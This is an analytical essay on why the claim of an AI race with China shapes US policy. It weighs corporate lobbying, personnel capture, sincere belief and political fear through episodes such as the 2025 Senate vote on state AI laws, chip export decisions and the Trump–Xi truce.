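Military contractors used the race claim to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War."

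Other companies used the race claim to oppose regulation. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though this does not show that the warning persuaded him.

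OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. The copyright argument has some merit, since Chinese developers may ignore American copyright. But invoking China also let OpenAI present a commercial dispute with authors and publishers as a matter of national security. Sam Altman had made a similar appeal in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

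*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators repeated the link. One speaker cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". China could thus be presented both as a rival that would overtake the United States if it regulated AI and as a warning about regulation itself.

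The dispute over chip exports fits the lobbying explanation best. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, wants tighter controls. Both companies argue from the premise of a race with China, and each favors the policy that suits its business. In August 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia was among the companies that objected, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

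People whose arguments match their interests may still be sincere. Someone who believes that America wins by spreading its technology has a good reason to work at Nvidia, and someone who fears Chinese AI has a good reason to join Anthropic. Transformer acknowledges that some promoters of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and funded some of the research institutes whose ideas shaped Biden's chip policy. The article criticises both, which makes it more credible.

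Lobbying explains what companies ask for in the name of the race, but not why politicians find the race claim convincing. The chip controls of 2022 cost one of America's most valuable industries sales in China. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and other company heads asked for a slowdown, and Trump and Speaker Johnson used the race claim to refuse. This suggests that the claim is more than a tool of the leading AI companies, since it kept its force when they wanted something else. But other parts of the industry still had a use for it. A month before the calls for a slowdown, Zuckerberg urged "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

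### Who held the posts

McCourt's article on policy capture in The National Interest covered China policy in general. In it, he conceded that Washington was bound to give up its "rose-tinted views" of China whoever was in charge. Capture therefore explains how far policy moved and who was left out more than why it moved at all.

Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, described on the podcast Computer Says Maybe how Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, came to lead the National Security Commission on AI. Schmidt was already advising the Pentagon on innovation when, in late 2017, he began warning forcefully that China was beating the United States at AI. Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote a letter in favour of a national commission. Schmidt, who had essentially suggested the idea, became its chairman, and he also had investments in technology companies. Capture and lobbying are hard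 to separate in a case like this because the person with the commercial interest also held the official post.

Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, later worked in Biden's White House. Transformer, citing Wired, reports that work by a small group including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan led to the 2022 chip controls. Trump instead brought in David Sacks, a technology investor; Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz; and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI.

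Chip policy changed along with the appointments. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Many experts outside government had opposed or defended chip controls throughout, so the arguments had changed much less than the appointments, which is the pattern to expect if capture explains the policy.

But the government kept making the race claim after the personnel changed. Biden's officials cited it to justify restricting chip sales, and Trump's cited it to defend them. Capture can explain this only if both presidents chose from a pool of candidates who already accepted the claim, and then something else must explain how that pool formed. Candidates may have believed there was a race, learned that doubting it hurt their prospects, or come from companies that promoted it.

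### What officials say in private

The best evidence for sincere belief in the race claim comes from the Biden administration. In January 2025, Axios reporters described their background conversations with unnamed senior aides to the president. Every conversation "came back to China", they wrote in a passage that Transformer also quotes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer extract, which says the aides had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs but were "unusually blunt in private" that the aim was to stop China from getting ahead.

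The aides apparently sounded more hawkish in private than in public. If fear were driving them, they would have sounded tough in public and admitted their doubts in private. If they were simply saying what they believed, they would have sounded the same in both settings. Perhaps they held back in public because they thought voters, or their own party, would rather hear about jobs and safety. The interviews are limited evidence, though, because officials speaking on background expect to see their words in print. Senior aides to a president also have less reason than junior aides to worry about what a future employer will think.

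Officials also had grounds for believing the claim. China had made its ambitions public in a 2017 plan, and the technology was advancing quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade. An official who considered the plan and such forecasts could sincerely conclude that the United States was in a race.

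A sincere official could also conclude that racing was a mistake. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the first country to build superintelligent AI could dominate the rest, but they oppose a race because the United States might lose it, a country that feared falling behind might start a war, and hurried developers might lose control of the AI. Someone can therefore believe that AI is powerful and China is dangerous without supporting a race, so sincere belief cannot fully explain why officials heard so much more about winning than about the dangers of racing.

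Siegel said many people privately admit, "really cynically," that they will use the China argument in Congress because "it gets the people going." If this is accurate, their public and private views differ because the argument works, not because they are hiding doubts to protect themselves. A survey that found such a gap would be evidence of fear only if it also recorded why people said what they did not believe.

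On China policy as a whole, Cerny and Truex found that experts gave nearly the same answers whether or not they had to give their names. No comparable survey exists for the AI race. The prediction that secure people speak more boldly fits the evidence somewhat better, since Sanders, Graylin and the company heads all had little to lose. Yet many of the claim's strongest promoters are just as secure. Schmidt and the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", could change their minds without anyone's permission. Security seems to let people say what they think, including those who think America must win.

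### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, senators had to choose between the race argument and something their voters cared about. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. He argued that companies could not keep up with China while complying with fifty sets of rules. Before the vote, he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China".

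Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*; Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). The only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, told The Dispatch that China was not regulating AI province by province. Tillis had announced two days before the vote that he would not run again, so he was among the senators with the least to fear from voters, which suggests that he believed the race argument.

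The tally exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly lost. A day or so earlier, he had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's safety and the use of people's images. According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, this compromise had momentum until Blackburn abandoned it less than 24 hours after making the deal. If she had kept to it, Cruz might have won at least half of what he wanted with the race argument.

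Even so, the vote is evidence against the strongest version of the fear explanation. A powerful committee chairman publicly threatened to accuse colleagues of helping communist China, and the threat did not keep his own party behind the moratorium. But Republicans had enough other respectable reasons to oppose it that they didn't have to argue about China. Seventeen Republican governors, forty state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation opposed it. Blackburn could say that she was protecting children and Tennessee's musicians. States that regulated AI also risked losing money from a $42 billion broadband programme, and Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this condition backfired by giving opponents another grievance.

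The senators who won the vote did not reject the race claim either. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the successful amendment with Blackburn, had said at a hearing that May, "we want to win against China," as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records. After the vote she looked forward to a federal framework that would speed up "U.S. leadership in AI". The senators showed that they could accept the race claim and still refuse what Cruz wanted to do with it. The vote did not test whether any of them would have felt free to say that there was no race.

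The vote was also a defeat for lobbyists. The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and Sacks and Kratsios supported it from the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents also lobbied. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements on conservative channels reminding viewers of Cruz's past alarm about AI "going rogue".

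The defeat did not last. In November House Republican leaders considered overriding state AI laws through the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025), and on December 11 Trump issued an executive order against those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a president can issue one to discourage such laws without the support of 51 senators. The order fits policy capture better than the Senate vote does. People who accepted the race argument had more power in the White House than in Congress, and they used it to change policy.

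### The postponed executive order

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and did not want the order to endanger that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

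The order would have done very little to slow anyone down. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that mostly told the government to strengthen its own computer systems. The draft also invited developers to let officials and trusted partners examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, to find and fix security flaws. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out any licensing requirement.

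Trump's stated reason for postponing the signing may not have been the real one. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks, who had by then left the White House, called the president that morning. He told Trump that some in the industry worried a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. Another source said that Trump "just hates regulation." According to some sources in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend.

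Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a nearly identical text. The main changes cut the period for early government access from 90 days to 30 and gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The race with China had not changed in those twelve days. Either the shorter period satisfied Trump's concern, or the race was a convenient reason for a delay he wanted on other grounds. At most, the industry gained a short postponement and 60 fewer days of government access from the argument, in a programme that was voluntary anyway.

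This episode offers little evidence that fear explains the race claim's hold on policy. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had attacked Sanders's panel a few weeks earlier, was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Days before the planned ceremony, Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the Trump-supporting right had asked for mandatory testing of advanced models, which goes well beyond what the draft order proposed. Nobody could plausibly call Bannon soft on China, which probably made the request easier to make. A Democratic staff member with the same opinion would have less protection from that charge.

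Lobbying explains the phone call and the shorter access period fairly well. Capture explains them only in part, because Sacks no longer held a post and the officials who did were divided. Frazier and Rozenshtein put more weight on the lack of a settled process, which left policy dependent on whoever had last spoken to the president. They also thought "voluntary" had become the ceiling for AI policy in this administration. That has held since. When the White House announced another order and an agreement with the industry on September 29, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

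### How much is left for fear to explain

These explanations can easily be true together, even of one person. A senator might believe in the race, receive donations from an AI company, and fear that an opponent will run advertisements about China. If any two of these reasons would be enough to decide the senator's vote, removing any one of them would not change it, and someone who tested each reason separately would conclude that none of them mattered. There may therefore be no good answer to what percentage of the claim's influence is due to fear, even with perfect information about everyone's motives.

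The explanations also reinforce one another. Lobbying works better on people who already believe that China is dangerous. Officials who believe in the race appoint others who do, which gives ambitious young analysts a reason to keep quiet about any doubts. Fear could be silencing these analysts while leaving hardly any trace in votes, executive orders or the private remarks of presidential aides.

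A list experiment could estimate how many AI policy staff say they accept the race claim without believing it. Researchers would give half of a sample three uncontroversial statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half would get the same statements plus one saying that America must win an AI race with China. If the first group agreed with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.35, about 55 percent would privately accept the race claim, although no individual would have revealed an opinion. If 80 percent accepted it when asked directly, about 25 percent would be saying something they did not believe. The method needs many respondents to give a precise answer, and it would not separate people who were afraid from cynics or people protecting a company's interests.

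Nobody has published such a figure for the AI race. Officials' private remarks are direct evidence that belief sustains the race claim, and companies' own submissions are direct evidence that commercial interest does. The evidence that fear sustains it comes mostly from the wider debate on China. Fear's share could be small, or it could be large among junior staff and close to nothing among the senators and executives quoted in newspapers.

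## When China hawks bore the cost

China hawks say they were the dissenters before 2017, and since Trump's trade truce with Xi in October 2025, those inside his administration have again had reason to be careful what they say. Comparing the two periods helps show whether the pressure comes from hawkishness itself or from whoever holds power. Most of the evidence suggests it comes from whoever holds power, because people who want posts and influence adjust to those who can grant them. But hawks have rarely faced the charge of serving a foreign government, and Congress stayed hawkish after the president softened.

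### Hawks in the years of engagement

In February 2014 James Fanell, who would write the hawks' rival letter in 2019, was intelligence director of the Pacific Fleet. He told a naval conference that month that China's military was preparing for a "short, sharp war" against Japanese forces in the East China Sea. The Pentagon distanced itself from the remark. The Navy removed him from his post that November, and he retired soon afterwards. The Navy did not say that the speech was the reason, and press reports mentioned a separate inquiry. His case is about as hard to interpret as Susan Thornton's, and other officers could draw the same lesson from it that diplomats drew from hers.

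Hawks also faced dismissive labels. In *The China Fantasy* (2007), the journalist James Mann described a "lexicon of dismissal", terms such as "China bashing" and "Cold War mentality" that supporters of engagement used against their critics. Like "panda hugger", these terms describe the critic's state of mind without addressing the argument. The retired intelligence officer who told McCourt "They mocked us" was remembering the same treatment.

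Two of the 55 people whom Cerny and Truex interviewed recalled that hawks had felt marginalised in the free-trade era. One of them also said that their boss had censored an article for criticising current China policy, and complained of "macho talk" with little room for nuance. Having noticed pressure in both directions makes this interviewee a better witness than a hawk or dove who complained only of pressure on their own side, but two recollections are still limited evidence.

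Some pressure to be soft on China continued after the policy turn of 2017. A few survey respondents had been told to "tone it down". One described an "unwritten pressure" among people who work on global development to support cooperation with China on health and climate. Another wrote that on the left, any criticism of China counted as "dangerous Asia-bashing". These were a small minority of the accounts, but they suggest that people feel pressure toward whatever view prevails where they work.

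The same seems to hold in Beijing. According to The Wire China, Truex said Chinese colleagues had told him that a similar study in China would find the same thing "on steroids". The pressure there would be to sound tough on the United States, and it would be too strong for anyone to run the study.

Engagers called hawks alarmists or ideologues, and sometimes racists, but seldom agents of another country, a charge doves do face. One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees described friends, all prominent scholars, being treated as almost "part of a fifth column". Many hawks believe events after 2017 proved them right. Being right helps a person suspected of disloyalty much less, because the suspicion was never about accuracy.

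### The truce of October 2025

China hawks had Trump's favour at the start of his second term. In January 2025 his nominees were more hawkish than the average China expert, and Mike Waltz, his choice for national security adviser, had said the United States was in a new Cold War with China. By April, Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, as Responsible Statecraft recounts.

Beijing then used its hold on rare earths, the minerals used in magnets, motors and weapons, as leverage. China mines about 69 percent of the world's supply and processes 92 percent, according to Lin and colleagues. A senior official told The Wall Street Journal that American car plants could have stopped within two or three months without more Chinese magnets. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October, China suspended its harshest rare earth controls for a year and promised to buy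 soybeans again. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended a rule that extended export controls to companies at least half owned by firms already restricted.

The softening had started before Busan. In June a planned meeting between Taiwan's defence minister and Pentagon officials fell through, and in July the administration reportedly refused to let Taiwan's president stop in New York. Some observers thought the administration was limiting contact with Taiwan to protect the trade talks. By early October, hawks feared it was sidelining them as the technology industry gained influence, according to Bloomberg's *China Hawks Grow Queasy Over Trump's Push for Deals With Beijing* (2025).

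"China hawk" was also becoming an insult. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on a podcast in September 2025 that some people wore the name as a badge of honour when it was really a badge of shame. Huang wanted to sell chips to China, so his contempt for the people trying to stop him is unsurprising. But Trump listened to him, and approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China that December.

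### Officials told not to disrupt it

The most direct account of pressure on hawks is Politico's *Walking on eggshells* (Nerozzi and Messerly, 2026), published in April 2026, a month before Trump's state visit to China. It reported that officials were under orders not to upset relations with Beijing, so that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, would have as much room as possible to negotiate. "They're all walking on eggshells," a former Trump official said. Bessent and Stephen Miller, a deputy White House chief of staff, were enforcing the orders.

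The sources for this were anonymous, and several were outside the government. But the administration's actions fit the account. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that the White House had rolled back planned tariffs and investigations into hackers, approved Chinese investments in sensitive technology, and softened its rhetoric, according to The Washington Stand's *Trump Reverses Course on China, Worrying National Security Experts* (2026).

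In *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks*, Drezner (2026), a scholar of international politics, describes a trade conference in Washington where a senior administration official repeatedly scolded Europeans for depending on China. Drezner asked him why Trump pressed his allies harder than he pressed Beijing. The official, who had promised to stick to facts, grew emotional and insisted that Trump had been very tough. His main evidence was that his Chinese counterpart had called him a tough negotiator. A former Trump official later told Drezner that hawks in the administration were suffering from "severe cognitive dissonance".

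Much like the doves Cerny and Truex interviewed, the official had to defend in public a policy he may not have believed in, and he did so in the language of toughness. Other hawks spoke anonymously. In May, a senior official outside the small Bessent group running the talks told NOTUS that "those of us who are strong on China" wanted to use a pending sale of Boeing aircraft to win concessions on rare earths.

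However, a presidential order is different from a social cost. Presidents are entitled to expect officials to carry out their policy, and an official who keeps quiet because of an order need not fear for their reputation. The order also applies only within the government, and Matt Pottinger, who is now outside it, criticised the new line openly. A dove in 2023 had no single superior to blame and no obvious place to go to escape the pressure, because the same expectations prevailed in think tanks, congressional offices and campaigns.

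There is also no good evidence that hawks lost their jobs for opposing the truce. Trump dismissed David Feith, a hawk who handled technology on the National Security Council staff, in April 2025, and Waltz lost his post in May. Both left months before Busan. Press reports linked Feith's dismissal to an activist's campaign against staff she considered disloyal to Trump, and Waltz had embarrassed the White House by adding a journalist to a group chat about air strikes. Peter Navarro and Elbridge Colby, two of the best-known hawks in the administration, were still in office when Politico described the order. They lost influence, which is roughly what the engagers lost after 2017.

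### Congress and the September summit

Republicans in Congress were freer to dissent than officials were. In December 2025, days before Trump approved the H200 sales, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced a bill to keep advanced chips from China for 30 months. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, with strong bipartisan support, a bill that would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. Trump's suggestion that Chinese carmakers might build in America had almost no support in either party or in his own departments, according to The Star's *Trump's China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration* (2026). He had gone further during the May visit, welcoming Chinese students, defending purchases of farmland and saying that both countries spy.

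Xi came to Washington in late September. Many Republicans had expected Trump to put pressure on him, as ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026) noted, but Trump announced no victories. He said that "our farmers are going to be happy" without explaining why, according to Holland and Brunnstrom's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) records that the two governments agreed on new mechanisms for trade and investment and opened an official dialogue on AI, but left Taiwan and the competition over technology unresolved. David Sacks, an Asia specialist who shares his name with Trump's former AI adviser, was more critical. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026), he found no progress on regulating AI and suggested that the visit had set "a new low for substance".

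By November, accusations of softness on China had returned to the cabinet. Investigators and journalists were looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of moving advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Huang briefly lost his job over the scandal. Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to act despite months of warnings, according to Raw Story's *Civil war inside Trump's cabinet trails him to high-stakes summit* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal. The affair gave hawks such as Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, "new ammunition". Bessent had enforced the truce in April, but whatever he believed about chips, he evidently thought that accusing a colleague of going easy on China could still do damage.

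Hours after the White House ordered the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely, Trump said that he understood "both sides" and had yet to decide (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, 2026). He was about to leave for another meeting with Xi, and he told reporters that it was unwise to "insult China just before you get there" (Political Wire, *Trump's Advisers Are at War Over China*, 2026). He then helped Huang get his job back.

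House committees questioned Huang for 11 hours on December 1, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump's China policy satisfies neither hawks nor doves* (2026). Eight days earlier, a reporter had asked Trump whether it mattered that Megaspeed's former boss had allegedly been in contact with Chinese intelligence. "China speaks to everybody," he replied. "That doesn't make them bad." Senators would probably not have accepted that answer from Thornton at her confirmation hearing.

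### Why a hawk can soften more cheaply

Political scientists have an old saying for this, that only Nixon could go to China. The idea is that voters learn more from a concession when it comes from someone who dislikes making them. Suppose a president is offered 100 deals with a rival, 50 of them good for the country and 50 bad. A dove accepts all the good ones and 40 of the bad ones. A hawk accepts only 30 of the good ones, but just five of the bad. A voter who cannot judge a signed deal on its merits should think it 56 percent likely to be good if the president is a dove (50 out of 90) and 86 percent likely if the president is a hawk (30 out of 35). The hawk's selectiveness earns more trust, but it also means turning down 20 deals that would have helped the country.

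Kenneth Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, built a formal model of how elections affect such choices. If the other side takes advantage of a dove's overture, voters may conclude that the dove was too trusting and elect someone tougher. A hawk whose overture fails this way has less to fear, since few voters will suspect a hawk of being soft. Hawks are therefore in a better position at home to make the first move.

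Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) tested the idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, using a series of survey experiments with American respondents. Each respondent read about a fictional president, randomly described as a hawk or a dove, who either made a conciliatory move toward a foreign rival or kept to the existing policy. Respondents then rated the president's performance. Because one type of president might simply be more popular, Mattes and Weeks needed to know how much conciliation changed the rating of each.

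Conciliation served the hawks better. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it. They tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate, while a dove who did the same only confirmed what they already thought. The hawk kept the advantage even when the effort failed, as Schultz's reasoning would suggest.

Trump partly fits the theory. He began the trade war, and Drezner thinks Trump's hawkishness on China may have changed the foreign policy community more than any of his other beliefs did. A Democratic president who sold H200 chips to China and shrugged off contacts with its intelligence services would probably have faced far worse than grumbling from Republicans.

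But Trump is also famous for wanting deals, which should weaken the effect. If voters think he would accept 45 of the good deals and 36 of the bad ones, they learn no more from his signature than from the dove's. His hold on his party may explain as much as his reputation does. Republican officials who disliked the truce faced a president who could dismiss them, and he would have had that power even if he had never criticized China. The experiments described a president without a party machine or staff, so they cannot separate these two explanations.

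Either way, the leader has the advantage. A think tank analyst who recommended the same concessions in 2023 had no trade war to point to, and the truce does not change that. The truce may still help the analyst, because it is harder to call a policy unthinkable when a Republican president is carrying it out.

### What the truce reveals about the AI race

The AI race claim did not weaken as relations with China improved, at least among top politicians, which suggests that it was not just one part of a general hostility to China. On September 13, 2026, Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson both invoked the race to reject a slowdown, eleven days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Even Amy Kremer, a Republican critic of data centres who wanted guardrails on AI, said they should be designed "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to Fox News' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium,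 warns China could win AI race* (2026).

This is evidence against the idea that Trump and his cabinet talk about AI as they do because they fear looking soft on China. Since Busan, officials have had more reason to worry about provoking Beijing than about appeasing it, and Trump has repeatedly shown that he does not mind sounding friendly to China. Yet they have kept talking about the AI race. The argument does not apply to congressional staff or Democrats, who still work among people who treat being soft on China as a serious accusation.

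The race claim may no longer depend on hostility toward China. Trump's version hardly requires treating China as an enemy. If winning means that the world runs on American technology, a president can compete with China in AI, sell it chips and toast its leader in the same month, much as companies compete with their own customers. The claim also provides an argument against regulation at home, regardless of relations with Beijing.

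Alternatively, opinion about AI may change more slowly than diplomacy. The truce was less than a year old in September, and Washington took years to abandon engagement. The hawkish consensus had also survived the truce. Trump's government still enforced most of its restrictions on Chinese technology, Congress wanted more of them, and most Americans still had an unfavourable view of China. The truce mainly changed what the president did and what his officials could say, so it is a weaker test than it appears.

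The evidence so far fits a position between these two. A politician no longer has to be hawkish to invoke the race, as Trump has shown. But a warning about losing the race can persuade only people who mind being overtaken by China, so it probably still depends on an audience that distrusts Beijing. If that distrust keeps fading, as polls show it has since 2023, the argument should slowly lose force, even if politicians keep making it.

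The truce expires in January 2027, giving researchers a chance to learn more. They could count how often members of Congress and the administration mention an AI race each month, then compare the count with the timing of tariffs, summits and other events in relations with Beijing, and of bills and orders to regulate AI. If mentions of a race rise and fall with relations, they are still part of the wider argument about China. If they jump whenever someone proposes a safety rule, regardless of relations, they have become mainly an argument about regulation.
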